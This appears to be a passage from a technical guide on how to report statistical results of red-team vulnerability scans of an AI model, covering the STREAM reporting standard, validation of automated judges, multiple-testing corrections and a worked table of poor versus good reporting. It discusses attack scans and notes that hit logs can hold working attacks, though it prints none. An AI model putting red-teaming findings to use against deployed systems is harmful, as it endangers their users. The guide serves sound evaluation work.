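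McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a more detailed standard for how AI developers should report tests for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Under their checklist, developers should report the number of test items and runs, uncertainty measures, and whether anyone compared an automated grader with people or another grader. They should also state what result would prove the report's conclusions wrong, and whether they registered this in advance.

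STREAM's requirement for graders is too weak for a safety scan. In its sample text, three experts grade 192 of 1,920 responses, and their grades correlate with the automated ones at about 0.8 on average. A high correlation shows that the grader ranks responses much as the experts do, but a grader that is consistently too harsh can do this and still flag many harmless responses.

STREAM's summary checklist has no item on multiple testing either. This omission matters less in a report with a few planned benchmark results than in a scan that highlights the worst of 300. Reports that compare versions also need to state which prompts, scoring and settings the evaluator kept the same, and how the comparison accounts for uncertainty, as *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks.

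Publishing everything can compromise security, because a hit log may contain working attacks. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving dangerous details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and publishing that body's statement. The number of tests, the detector's error rates and the correction don't reveal attacks, so there is little reason to withhold them.

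### A model statement for the example scan

Suppose that in the example scan, one judge scored all 300 pairs with a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 3%, and the operator tolerates a failure rate of up to 3%. A model at that limit has a hit rate of 0.7 × 3% + 0.03 × 97%, or 5.0%, which is the scan's benchmark rate. The team then collected 200 new responses for each finding. Both versions of the statement below describe the same results.

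| | Poor version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | We tested the model for vulnerabilities. | We tested whether the model's hit rate exceeds 5% on each probe-detector pair. A model that fails on 3% of prompts, the most we tolerate, would have this hit rate. |
| Tests | The scan covered hundreds of attacks. | We chose 300 pairs before the scan, and all of them finished. Each had 100 different prompts with one response per prompt. We used model version 2.1 at temperature 1 with the standard system prompt. The appendix lists every pair. |
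| Detector | An AI judge with 91% accuracy scored the responses. | Judge version 4, with a threshold of 0.5, caught 210 of 300 labelled failures (70%, 95% interval 64% to 75%). It wrongly flagged 30 of 1,000 harmless responses (3%, interval 2.0% to 4.3%). |
| Correction | All findings are statistically significant. | We applied Benjamini-Hochberg to all 300 pairs at a false discovery rate of 10%. |
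| Findings | The model has 36 vulnerabilities. The worst attack succeeds 22% of the time. | The scan produced 26 findings. We retested each on 200 new prompts and applied Holm's correction at a family-wise error rate of 5%. This confirmed 25 findings, with hit rates of 10% to 20% on the new prompts. The other had 11 hits in 200, so we do not count it as confirmed. |
| Other pairs | The model is secure against the other 264 attacks. | We have not shown that the other 274 pairs are safe. The scan had an 84% chance of listing a pair with a true hit rate of 15%, but only a 30% chance for one with 10%. Two pairs had no hits. Allowing for all 300 pairs and for missed failures, the model could still fail on up to 12% of their prompts. |
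| Limits | None stated. | These figures assume independent responses and a judge that is equally accurate on every pair. If its false-positive rate were 4.3%, the benchmark would be 6.3% and the weakest confirmed finding would drop out. |

Most of the numbers in the poor version are accurate. The judge was correct on 91% of the labelled responses, 36 pairs had a p-value of 0.05 or less, and the worst pair had 22 hits in 100. But readers would not learn that about eight of the 36 findings are probably false, or that several of the "secure" pairs probably have real failures. They also would not learn that the 22% is the highest of 300 hit rates and is not corrected for the judge's errors.

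### Choosing an error rate for the purpose

The good version uses two error rates because the scan had two stages. The first produced a list for the team to check, so a few false findings were acceptable. The second determined which findings the team would state as fact.

A release decision needs upper limits on hit rates as well as findings, because a strict correction prevents false alarms but misses more failures. The operator can get a lower joint limit by naming the most critical probes in advance. With 100 clean responses per probe, the joint limit is 5.2% for 10 critical probes, compared with 8.3% for 300 probes.

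The 5% and 10% levels in the table below are starting points. An operator who considers missed failures worse than false alarms can raise them.

| Purpose | Error rate to limit | Method | What else to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sweep | False discovery rate, 10% | Benjamini-Hochberg on all pairs, or the two-step category method if failures are likely to cluster | The chance of detecting a failure of a stated size |
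| Release decision | Family-wise error rate, 5% | Holm on new responses for the pairs that could block the release | Joint upper limits for critical probes without a finding |
| Comparison of versions, when one regression would stop the update | Family-wise error rate, 5% | Paired tests with Westfall-Young | A rerun of the old version with the same settings |
| Comparison of versions, when engineers will check the list | False discovery rate, 10% | Paired tests with Benjamini-Hochberg | The same rerun |
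| Public claim that a failure can happen | None | A person confirms one genuine case | The settings and the number of attempts |
| Public claim that a failure happens too often | Family-wise error rate, 5% | Holm on new responses, with human labels for a sample of the hits | The benchmark rate and an interval for the failure rate |
| Public claim that a scan found nothing | 5% chance that any stated limit is too low | Exact upper limits with Bonferroni across all probes | The detector's sensitivity and a positive control |
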